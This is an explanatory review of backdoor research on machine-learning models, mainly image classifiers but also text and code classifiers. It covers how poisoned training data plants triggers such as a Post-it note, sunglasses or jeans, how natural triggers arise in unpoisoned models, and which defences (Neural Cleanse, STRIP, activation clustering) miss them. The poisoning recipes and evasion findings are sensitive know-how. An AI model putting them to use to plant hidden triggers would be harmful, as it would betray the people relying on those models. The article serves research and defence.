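# Backdoor triggers made from natural features: why they survive fine-tuning and how defences fare against them

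## How a backdoor is planted, measured and spread

A backdoor in a machine-learning model, which some researchers call a "trojan", is a learned link between a trigger, which is some feature of the input, and an output that an attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like a normal model, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Most triggers in that research are artificial, such as a small block of bright pixels in one corner, but features of ordinary data can also serve as triggers.

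Training a large model is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a model that a stranger has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model. Its example was a system that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed near the bottom of the sign. The target label, which is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present, was "speed limit". To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training pictures of stop signs, pasted the square onto the copies, relabelled them "speed limit", and trained the system on the originals and copies together.

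The finished model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office after sticking a real Post-it on it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A user who checks the average accuracy sees a gap of 0.7 points and has little reason to worry. The average hides a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But the user's test pictures contain no yellow squares, so they don't trigger the behaviour the attacker wants.

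*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates attackers who can only tamper with training data from those who also run the training. Someone who slips doctored pictures into a public data set can only tamper with the data. A company that trains models for hire can adjust the trigger and the model together.

### The poisoning objective

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to reduce a loss. The loss is a score of how wrong the model is on an example, and it grows as the model gives less probability to the label it was supposed to give. An attacker who wants a backdoor adds a second loss to the ordinary one. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, write the combined objective, in slightly different notation, as

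$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(1-\alpha)\,L(F(x;\theta),\,y)\;+\;\alpha\,L(F(T(x);\theta),\,y_t)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the attacker's data $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that data. $F(x;\theta)$ is the output of the model $F$ with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. $T(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target label. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the triggered pictures count compared with the clean ones. When $\alpha$ is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary training on clean pictures.

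An example with invented probabilities shows how the two terms work. Take $\alpha = 0.2$, the value Fan and colleagues use, and the common cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the wanted label. Suppose a model gives a clean stop sign a 90% probability of being a stop sign, for a loss of about 0.11, but gives the sign with the yellow square only a 10% probability of being a speed limit, for a loss of about 2.30. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30, or roughly 0.54, and more than four fifths of it comes from the triggered picture despite its low weight. The easiest way to reduce the total is for the model to learn to associate the square with "speed limit". If it comes to give that label 90% on the triggered picture and keeps its 90% on the clean one, the total drops to about 0.11.

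Fan and colleagues call the weight $\alpha$ the poisoning rate, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the share of training examples that the attacker has doctored. The two are close in practice, because an attacker who can only supply data controls the weight by supplying more or fewer doctored pictures. In *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), for example, the attacker doctors 20 of the 64 examples it feeds to the model at each training step, which gives a weight of about 0.31.

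The weight is hard for the attacker to choose. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) treats the backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside its main one. The two tasks conflict, since one requires the answer "stop" and the other "speed limit" for nearly the same picture, and with badly chosen weights the model fails to learn one of them. Gu and colleagues saw the trade-off in a classifier of handwritten digits, where errors on triggered digits became rarer and errors on clean digits more common as the share of doctored images grew. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume an attacker who can only slip code into the training software and never sees the resulting model, so their code recalculates the weights during training.

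### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target label. For example, a model that correctly labels 920 of 1,000 test pictures has a clean accuracy of 92%. If the trigger is then added to all 1,000 and the model assigns 950 of them to the target label, its ASR is 95%.

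Even a model with no backdoor has an ASR above zero when it is counted this way. Suppose the model ignores the trigger and spreads its 80 mistakes evenly over the classes. It still assigns about 100 of the 1,000 triggered pictures to the target label, because 92 of them belong there and about eight others are misclassified. The ASR is therefore 10% without any attack. With a hundred classes of equal size, it would be 1%.

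Papers differ on whether to count the 92. *DeBackdoor* (2025) defines ASR over the whole test set and notes that some papers leave out pictures already in the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) leaves them out, which gives the harmless model above an ASR of 8 in 900, or under 1%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, which also removes the eight mistakes. The choice matters mainly for weak attacks. An ASR of 12% over all ten classes is barely above the harmless model's 10%, while 12% over the 900 other pictures means that the model gave 108 of them the attacker's label.

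Attack success rates (ASRs) near 10% are common on ten-class data. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which uses handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), reports success rates that start from 0.1 before the attack takes hold. Fan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models without any attack and measured ASRs between 10.06% and 11.07%. Such numbers would result from counting pictures that already belong to the target class, or from a trigger that spoils the picture so badly that the model's answers scatter evenly over the ten labels. In either case, 10% is roughly the floor.

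The floor holds only for a trigger that doesn't affect an unpoisoned model's predictions. Dao and colleagues tested a trigger optimised against the model, and it reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. Measuring the effect of poisoning therefore requires a control, an otherwise identical model trained without poisoning and tested with the same trigger. Gu and colleagues had one for a version of their attack that aimed to produce any wrong label. The yellow square cut the control's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it changes how the sign looks. The backdoored model's accuracy with the square was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of the loss.

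### Clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually for a short time and on a smaller data set. In clean fine-tuning, all the labels are correct and nobody has planted triggers in the pictures. This corresponds to setting $\alpha$ to zero in the objective above and starting from the backdoored parameters instead of random ones. People fine-tune to adapt a model to their own task, and also in the hope of removing a backdoor they suspect. The clean term contains no pictures with an artificial trigger, so it never directly penalises the link between such a trigger and the attacker's chosen label. If a backdoor of this kind fades, it is because the parameters that carried it have changed for other reasons.

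How far the parameters move depends on how long training lasts and which parts of the model it updates. Researchers usually measure training length in steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once after a small batch of examples. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, 15 steps of 32 pictures each make up roughly one epoch, or one pass over a participant's data.

Gu and colleagues tried an early version of this with their road signs. A user downloads the backdoored American model and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The user keeps the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and trains the last three from scratch. The American labels no longer apply, so the useful measure is accuracy. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. An American model without the backdoor, retrained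 the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoored model's larger drop shows that some of the backdoor survived in the layers the user kept.

### Federated and personalised federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant is a client, and a central server keeps the shared, global model. In each round of training, as Dao and colleagues describe it, the server sends the current global model to some randomly selected clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the result back, and the server averages the results into a new global model. FedAvg, the original version of this method, gives more weight to clients with more data. Many security studies weight all clients equally, which stops a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its data set.

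Because the server cannot see the clients' data, an attacker can use compromised clients to poison the model. A compromised client trains on the poisoning objective, an honest one trains with $\alpha$ at zero, and both send back parameters that look ordinary. Fan and colleagues simulate 100 clients, ten of them controlled by the attacker, and the server picks ten clients per round. On average one of the ten is compromised, though in about a third of rounds none is. With equal weights, a single poisoned update makes up a tenth of the average. Some attackers compensate by multiplying their change to the model so that it survives the averaging almost whole. One of the attacks that Fan and colleagues test multiplies it by ten.

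Clients' data also differ, often a lot. One simulated client in *Bad-PFL* holds 500 training pictures, including 258 of frogs and three of birds. A single global model may perform badly on such a client's data. Personalised federated learning lets each client keep a model adapted to its own data alongside the global one, and it comes in two main forms.

With full sharing, the client has a complete personal model, and a penalty pulls it towards the global one. For client $i$, training minimises

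$$L(F(x;\theta_i),\,y) + R(\theta_i,\theta_g)$$

averaged over that client's data, where $\theta_i$ are the personal parameters, $\theta_g$ the global ones, and $R$ a term that grows as the two move apart. A strong penalty keeps the personal model close to what everybody else has learned. A weak one lets it drift towards the client's own pictures. Ditto, one of the methods that recur in this literature, works this way. Some researchers also count plain fine-tuning of the global model on local data as full sharing.

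With partial sharing, the client copies some parameters from the global model and keeps the others private. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes the usual split, in which all clients share the feature encoder but each trains its own classifier. The encoder's layers turn a picture into a description of its contents, and the classifier, the last part of the model, turns that description into a label. FedRep divides the model this way. FedBN shares everything except the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between the other layers.

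A backdoor planted in the global model must also survive in the clients' personal models. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) reports that personalisation on clean local data can make a model forget the link between trigger and target label. Fan and colleagues therefore measure ASR on each client's personal model, using that client's own test set, and average the results. The 10% floor may not hold for every client. If the frog-heavy client's test pictures had the same mix as its training pictures, and the count included the target class, a harmless model would show an ASR of about 50% for the target label "frog".

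### Where a defender can act

Before training, whoever assembles the data can search it for suspicious examples and remove them. In federated learning the server never sees the data, but it can inspect clients' updates and discard the odd ones, or combine them by a rule that gives outliers less influence than a plain average does. The owner of a finished model can test it for a backdoor, or try to remove one by pruning neurons or training the model further. Once the model is in use, its operator can check each input for a trigger and reject any input that appears to contain one, or clean inputs before the model classifies them.

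## What makes a trigger natural

All of these defences depend on distinguishing a trigger from the ordinary contents of the data. This is manageable when the trigger is a square of fixed pixels, because cameras don't produce such squares. Researchers also study "natural" triggers and backdoors, but they use the word in three senses, and a trigger can be natural in one sense but not the others. Some mean that the trigger looks ordinary, some that clean data already links it to the target label, and some that nobody planted it.

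### Appearance, association and origin

Whether a trigger looks ordinary depends only on the input. A hat in a photograph looks ordinary, unlike a patch of coloured noise. Context matters because the standard is what usually occurs in the data. The Post-it that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign is an everyday object, but stop signs hardly ever carry one.

Whether clean data links the trigger to the target label depends on the training set. Deer have antlers, so a model trained on clean pictures of deer can learn to associate antlers with the label "deer". *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which adding antlers to pictures of other classes made CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify them as deer.

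Whether somebody planted the link is a question about the model's history. The input can't settle it, and often the model can't either.

A natural-feature trigger is built from features that occur in ordinary data. It is a target-class trigger if clean data already links those features to the target label, as it links antlers to "deer". It is an ordinary-object trigger if it looks natural but poisoning created the link, for example if an attacker trains a model to label any image containing a hat as "cat". Despite the name, an ordinary-object trigger can also be an attribute or style, such as a sepia tint. A natural backdoor is a trigger-like weakness in a model whose training data nobody poisoned.

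"Target-class trigger" and "natural backdoor" can apply to the same case, because the first term describes the trigger and the second describes the model. If antlers work as a trigger on an unpoisoned model, that model has a natural backdoor. An attacker could also poison a model using antlers as the trigger, and the trigger's effect would then come from both the clean data and the poisoning.

| Trigger and target label | Looks ordinary? | Linked in clean data? | Planted? | Name |
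|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, "speed limit" | No | No | Yes | Artificial trigger |
| Hat, "cat", in a poisoned model | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary-object trigger |
| Antlers, "deer", in a poisoned model | Yes | Yes | Reinforced by poisoning | Target-class trigger |
| Antlers, "deer", in an unpoisoned model | Yes | Yes | No | Target-class trigger, natural backdoor |
| Computed noise patch, any label, in an unpoisoned model | No | Possibly, through fine textures | No | Natural backdoor |

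A natural backdoor can have a trigger that looks unnatural, such as a noise patch, because "natural" refers only to how the model came about.

Some real cases don't fit neatly into one row. A clean data set may already contain a few cats in hats, in which case the attacker strengthens a weak link instead of creating one. A model's history can also be unclear, since nobody can check every picture in a data set collected from the web, and a model that its owner calls clean may have trained on doctored examples.

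### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make an already trained model err. It often works on only one image. A planted trigger works on nearly any image, and the model responds to it because of how it was trained. A universal adversarial perturbation is more like a trigger, since a single change misleads the model on many images.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two differences between universal perturbations and natural backdoors. A universal perturbation in its original form has no target label, so any wrong answer counts as a success. It must also be too faint for people to notice, whereas a backdoor trigger may be visible as long as people still recognise the picture. Both differences concern which changes a researcher chooses to search for, so they leave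 open whether the model's underlying weakness is the same.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, who study language models for program code, propose a deeper difference. In their account, a universal perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity and need not correspond to anything meaningful. A natural backdoor comes from a correlation in the training data, for instance between a variable name and a label. To find such backdoors they use trigger inversion, a search for the trigger $t$ that solves

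$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(F(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y_t)\big]$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the input with the trigger inserted. This is the second term of the poisoning objective with the roles swapped. The poisoner holds the trigger fixed and adjusts the parameters $\theta$, while the search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the trigger.

A search for a universal perturbation with a target label would minimise much the same quantity as Chen and colleagues' search for natural triggers, so the method alone can't distinguish the two. They reply that their search exposes a weakness the model has already learned and doesn't create a new one. This is convincing for a particular trigger if its words accompany the label in the training data, which somebody has to check for each trigger.

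Backdoors and adversarial examples are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes them as very similar in behaviour. A patch that reliably causes errors could be either. The evaluators tried to make the distinction clearer by making their test models as resistant to adversarial perturbations as was reasonable, but the two were still confused throughout the programme.

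### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a label and a feature that isn't part of what the label means. If most pictures of cows show grass, a model may come to rely on the grass to identify cows. Antlers, by contrast, are a genuine feature of deer. A target-class trigger can use either kind of feature.

A spurious correlation in the training data may do little harm. A model can treat grass as evidence of a cow and still recognise a cow on a beach. The correlation amounts to a backdoor only if adding the feature to an image reliably makes the model predict the associated class, whatever else the image shows.

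Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker might exploit a natural trigger. In their example, a model classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Soccer fields often appear near schoolyards in its training data but seldom near military bases, so the model may mistake a base with a soccer field for a school. A military that knew of this error could hide a base from the model by building a soccer field on it.

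To measure such weaknesses, they compare error rates within a single class. Let $M$ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, let $Y$ be the true class, and let $Z$ be some attribute that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day. The effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ is

$$P(M=1 \mid Z=z,\,Y=y)\;-\;P(M=1 \mid Z=z',\,Y=y)$$

If a model misclassified 30% of bases photographed in the morning and 10% of the others, the effect would be 20 percentage points. This difference can be interpreted as causal only if the attributes are independent of the class and of each other, which the researchers concede is a strong assumption.

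They tried the method on a model that recognises about 60 kinds of site in satellite images with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the error rate between eight and nine in the morning differed from the rate at other times by more than 14 standard errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the difference may still be small, because in a big data set even a small difference can be many standard errors from zero. The score also counts errors of any kind. If the model is merely less reliable in the morning, an attacker can't control which answer it gives, as they could with a backdoor that has a target label.

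### The argument that triggers and features are indistinguishable

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, a defender can't tell a trigger from a feature. They define a feature as any function that takes a picture and returns 1 or 0, depending on, for example, whether the picture contains cat ears. A trigger is then a feature too, since some function returns 1 for exactly the pictures that contain it. The definition doesn't distinguish features that came with the data from features that an attacker added.

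The next premise is that detecting poisoned data requires a description of clean data. Statisticians have methods that provably work even when an adversary controls a small share of the data points. Those methods rely on strong assumptions about the clean points, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve, so that a point far from the rest is suspicious, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

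An attacker can also choose a trigger that might have been in the data anyway. Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They didn't change the labels, so each edited picture was still correctly labelled "cat". A model trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. The researchers describe the pasted hats as somewhat realistic and note that more careful editing could make them pass for real.

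Clean data contains features that already work as triggers. For example, an attacker can make an ordinary ImageNet model label a picture of something else "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to it. This would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions, even though the attacker hasn't touched the training data.

Two identical data sets could each contain 500 pictures of cats in hats for different reasons. In one, an attacker might have edited the hats in undetectably. In the other, the collectors might have happened to include photographs from a website for people who dress up their cats. Any detector that sees only the pictures and labels must give the same result for both, so it will either miss the attack or wrongly flag the clean data set.

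The tennis ball is a weaker example than the hat. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball contains both, so a model that answers "tennis ball" isn't plainly wrong. Antlers are a better example, since nobody would call a truck with antlers a deer.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to a defender who has nothing but the data, which is a narrower claim than the word "indistinguishable" suggests. A defender who knows where each picture came from, or who has a trusted copy of the data from before the attack, can compare the two cat collections and find the difference. Khaddaj and colleagues claim that every defence rests on some assumption, stated or not, and fails when an attacker breaks it, but they do not say that detection is hopeless.

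Khaddaj and colleagues find assumptions about backdoor attacks throughout the existing work on defences. Some defences assume that doctored examples are separate from clean ones in the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design the attack to avoid that separation. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which need not be true of a hat. Still others assume that doctored examples never improve the model's performance on clean ones, which can be false when the attacker leaves the labels correct. Khaddaj and colleagues' own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

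### Intent and rarity

An attacker made one of the two cat collections on purpose, which matters for deciding whom to blame. But a detector can't use intent as a test, because intent need not leave a mark on the data. Someone can also intend an attack without planting anything, as when they add a tennis ball to fool a model, and a careless collector can create a strong link between hats and cats without meaning to.

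Rarity looks more promising, because a detector can count. Attackers usually doctor a small share of the training pictures, so perhaps a feature that appears in few examples and strongly affects the model is likely to be a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give definitions that allow a test of this idea. The support of a feature $\phi$ is the set of training examples that contain it. Its strength is

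$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ such examples are in the training set. The margin is the score that the model gives to the example's label minus the highest score it gives to any other. Strength is thus the improvement from one more example.

Researchers tested a simple artificial trigger by putting a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and changing the labels of those pictures to the target label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more doctored pictures a model was trained on, the larger its margin on other doctored pictures, while its margin on clean pictures stayed the same.

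But harmless features can behave the same way. If a data set has only a few pictures of a rare dog breed, each additional one quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed, while another picture with sky or grass in it changes little. The dog breed is rare and strong, like the red square. Khaddaj and colleagues, citing earlier work by Vitaly Feldman, add that many features a model needs to do well on new data occur in only a few training examples. A defender who discards everything rare and influential will lose some of those along with the triggers. Levine and Feizi's method, for example, guarantees correct answers despite tampering, but Khaddaj and colleagues report that it can keep competitive accuracy only if the guarantee covers a limited number of doctored examples.

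Testing for rarity also misses natural backdoors that rely on common features. A tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10 show deer, so deer features are not rare there. Rarity is therefore unreliable as a general test, because it can both flag harmless features and miss backdoors. It may still work well enough when a defender has independent reason to think that the clean data has few important rare features.

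Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, the natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one instead. This is reasonable if the aim is to find dangerous features, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an attack took place.

### Backdoors in cleanly trained models

If clean data contains features that work as triggers, unpoisoned models should have backdoors too. Tao and colleagues set out to see how common they are. Their definition has three conditions. In the notation of the poisoning objective, with $H(x)$ for the label that a person would give the picture, they are

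$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x),y)\big]\le\eta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(F(T(x)),y_t)\big]\le\tau,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(H(T(x)),H(x))\big]\le\gamma$$

where $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds. The model must be accurate on clean inputs. One and the same transformation $T$ must send most inputs to the target label, whether they come from every class or from a single victim class. And the transformation must not change what a person takes the picture to show. Poisoning appears nowhere in the conditions, so they cover planted and natural backdoors alike.

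Since no one can compute $H$, the researchers replace the third condition with a limit on the size of the change. For a patch, they count the altered pixels. For a filter that tints the whole picture, they use another network to measure how much it changes the picture's style. In the survey, they counted a trigger if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated.

They downloaded 56 models from public collections and assumed all had been trained on clean data in the standard way. Forty classify images, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10. Fourteen classify text, such as film reviews, and two analyse computer programs. They also collected 20 types of planted backdoor from the literature and looked for natural counterparts. For image models, they tried five or six random target labels, usually working from a few hundred pictures or fewer, and then tested each trigger on the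 whole test set.

All 56 models had at least one natural backdoor. The researchers found 315, while existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign the same label to 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. In a film-review model, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed about 90% of verdicts from positive to negative. All 14 text models had triggers of at most ten words with an attack success rate above 80%.

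For the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the average ASRs were as follows. Each average uses the highest ASR that the researchers found for each model.

| Form of the trigger | Average ASR in unpoisoned models |
|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced with one from another class (composite) | 99.95% |
| Faint change to the whole picture (invisible) | 95.5% |
| Sunrise-like colour style | 89.8% |
| Small fixed patch | 88.3% |
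| Pattern blended over the picture | 86.4% |
| Patch that varies with the picture (dynamic) | 83.6% |
| Reflection, as in a window | 79.7% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Few altered pixels, different for each picture (input-aware) | 57.7% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

Most of these results, except those for warping, are far above the 10% floor for ten-class data. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping backdoors don't exist, and suggest this is because the planted version twists lines in a very specific way that doesn't occur in real pictures.

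Despite its near-perfect score, the composite result is weaker evidence than the small patches and faint changes, which leave most of the picture as it was. The composite replaces half of the picture, so it isn't clear that a person would still give the original label, and limiting the trigger's size is a poor substitute for asking people. The researchers find the score unsurprising.

The count of 315 depends on how many forms of trigger the researchers searched for. They also tried a form that no planted attack in their collection had used, which changes the picture's frequencies (how quickly brightness varies from pixel to pixel). It reached an average ASR of 89.4% in 20 models. Searching for other forms would presumably raise the count. But the searches optimised the triggers freely, so most of the results are weak evidence of how often an everyday object would work.

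### Where natural backdoors come from

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They suggest that models learn low-level features, such as fine textures and colours, that happen to correlate with a label, and that a trigger supplies those features in concentrated form. If so, different models trained on the same data should share weaknesses. To test this, they computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on models of other designs. Most triggers kept an ASR above 70%. The weakest, a change of style meant to work on every class, still changed the predicted label for around half of the test set on three of the new models.

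The design of the model mattered somewhat. Triggers computed on two models from one family worked well on its other members and mostly less well elsewhere, though one patch aimed at a single victim class worked on nearly every model. The researchers also retrained one model from scratch several times, changing one training setting at a time. Smaller batches lowered the attack success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked on at least roughly half of the pictures.

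This is good evidence for a shared cause, and the data is the obvious candidate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the transfer experiment varied the models but not the data. The models were also all convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns, so they may rely on texture whatever data they train on. Training the same model on altered data would be a more direct test.

Low-level features don't explain everything, either. Tao and colleagues retrained a model to resist small patches, which sharply weakened most of the other localised triggers but left composite triggers with a 100% success rate. Half an aeroplane presumably works because it looks like an aeroplane, which makes it more like antlers than like texture. Natural backdoors therefore probably have at least two sources: details that people overlook and features that they recognise.

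The explanation fits the observation that pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, hardly affects natural backdoors, because the model needs the same features for clean inputs. Results on program code are also consistent with it. Chen and colleagues examined 44 combinations of model, task and target label and found that natural backdoors were widespread. They identified bias in the data set as one cause and found that the training procedure had little influence. Inputs with natural triggers were also hard to separate from clean ones in the models' internal representations.

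### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

Tao and colleagues use the word "backdoor" even for unpoisoned models, where nobody planted one, by analogy with software. Programmers sometimes plant security holes, but most holes are mistakes, and an intruder can use either kind. Chen and colleagues use the term "natural backdoor" for the same reason. They add that a user may set one off by accident, since the trigger can be an ordinary variable name.

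Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans". They argue that "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model, whereas a model can be brittle or rely on a spurious feature without anyone having used that in an attack. They still use "Natural Trojans" in their executive summary, but their reason is good and fits the usage in software security, where engineers call an accidental hole a vulnerability and reserve "backdoor" for a deliberate way in. Tao and colleagues partly concede the point by using "backdoor vulnerability" as their general term.

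The case for calling a natural trigger a "backdoor" is that the attacker gets the same result, a chosen label on demand. How far that holds depends on how well natural triggers work. Chen and colleagues found them less effective than planted ones in code models. Reese and colleagues tested this on traffic-sign classifiers by computing patches for both clean and poisoned models. Some of the patches for poisoned models reproduced the planted trigger. Apart from those, no patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers exceeded an attack success rate of 80%, while the planted ones nearly always worked. The researchers conclude that natural and planted triggers are effectively different classes of attack.

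That seems too strong. Many of the tested models were trained against adversarial perturbations, which may have made the patches less effective, while the models that Tao and colleagues downloaded were mostly ordinary ones. Patch size also matters. Reese and colleagues also put patches in the corner of the picture, away from the sign. Patches covering about 0.4% of the picture typically had an ASR below 20%, while those covering 3.5% worked consistently well on both clean and poisoned models, apparently because the model mistook the patch for the main sign.

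## Everyday objects, attributes and writing styles as triggers

Sunglasses, jeans and biblical prose can all serve as ordinary-object triggers, but an attacker has to plant the link between them and the target label. Such triggers are practical to use. For example, someone can wear sunglasses in front of a camera without having to edit the image, and a guard who sees them has no reason to be suspicious.

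### Objects worn on the face

Gu and colleagues had tested only one real object, the Post-it, as a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven on face recognition models. They photographed ten volunteers with and without coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. This gave them 3,205 pictures, 535 of them without a trigger.

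They started from three networks pretrained on a large collection of faces, replaced the last layer with one for the ten volunteers, and trained only the last two layers. The attacker could add mislabelled pictures but could not control the training. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training pictures showed a volunteer wearing the trigger and were labelled with the target person's name. Each volunteer served as the target in turn, and the table gives the average attack success rates.

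| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Models without a backdoor scored about 10%, the level expected by chance with ten people. Clean accuracy stayed at 90% or above for every trigger except the earrings, which reduced it to 63% on DenseNet.

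The earrings did badly because they hang at the edge of the face, and the models rely mostly on the middle. Wenger and colleagues checked this by moving the objects with image-editing software and retraining the models. On VGG16, earrings in the centre of the face had an ASR of 99%, while sunglasses at the neck had only 81%. The researchers think that a model that can't use the earrings instead links the target label to the facial features of the people wearing them, and then misclassifies those people even without earrings. A high ASR can therefore be misleading. On DenseNet, a bandana at the neck had an ASR of 95%, but clean accuracy fell to 64%.

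The attack needs a lot of doctored data, between 15% and 25% of the training set, but an attacker who controls only some of the classes can still succeed. When the researchers added 65 public figures to the ten volunteers and chose targets among the public figures, five of the six remaining triggers had ASRs of 85% or more, and the tape had 68%. The attacker doesn't need photographs of people wearing the object, because models trained on photos with digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones.

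### Objects that already share a photograph

Because taking thousands of photographs is slow, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public collections for pictures that already contain a suitable trigger object. Despite the paper's title, they planted the backdoors in their models by relabelling pictures. For example, they took pictures showing a guitar and a pair of jeans together and changed the label from "guitar" to the target label.

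To find good triggers, they treated the collection as a network in which each point is a kind of object and a line joins two objects that appear in the same pictures. Each line is weighted by the number of those pictures. A well-connected object makes a promising trigger because it appears alongside many others. Jeans are one example, since they appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

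The researchers then chose which of these neighbours to poison by looking for a large group whose members rarely appear together. If guitars and motorcycles often shared a picture, the model might link the target label to one of them instead of to the jeans. They also required each class to have at least 200 clean pictures and 50 with the trigger, and ruled out people and body parts as triggers because these would set off the backdoor by accident.

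They then trained ten-class models after doctoring a fifth of the training data. On pictures from Open Images, a collection of 1.7 million photographs, the average ASR was 68% and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for models trained without a backdoor. On ImageNet, the ASR was 58% and clean accuracy dropped from 81% to 70%. When the researchers skipped the step that separates overlapping classes, clean accuracy fell to just under 60% on both collections.

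The results don't support Wenger and colleagues' claim that these models are behaviourally equivalent to models trained on hand-made data sets. Sunglasses in the face study triggered the backdoor nearly 100% of the time and barely reduced accuracy, while these triggers failed about a third of the time or more and reduced accuracy by 7 to 11 points. One likely reason is that jeans vary from picture to picture and may fill only a small part of each, whereas the volunteers in the face study all wore the same few objects.

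### Four defences against photographed objects

Both studies used the same four defences. Neural Cleanse applies trigger inversion to the finished model and flags it if one label is unusually easy to reach with a small change. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for doctored training pictures. The first groups pictures by the neurons they activate, and the second searches for statistical outliers inside the model. STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use, blending each one with random clean pictures and flagging it if the predicted label hardly changes. For the face study, the table gives the range over the six triggers that worked.

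| Defence | What the percentage counts | Faces | Public collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoored models caught | 0–60% | 16% |
| Activation clustering | Doctored pictures found | 41–54% | 9.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Doctored pictures found | 41–45% | 65% |
| STRIP | Triggered inputs found | 11–41% | 4% |

Neural Cleanse did best on the dot stickers and missed every model with a tattoo or bandana backdoor. Trigger size can't fully explain this, since the tattoos are about as small as the earrings.

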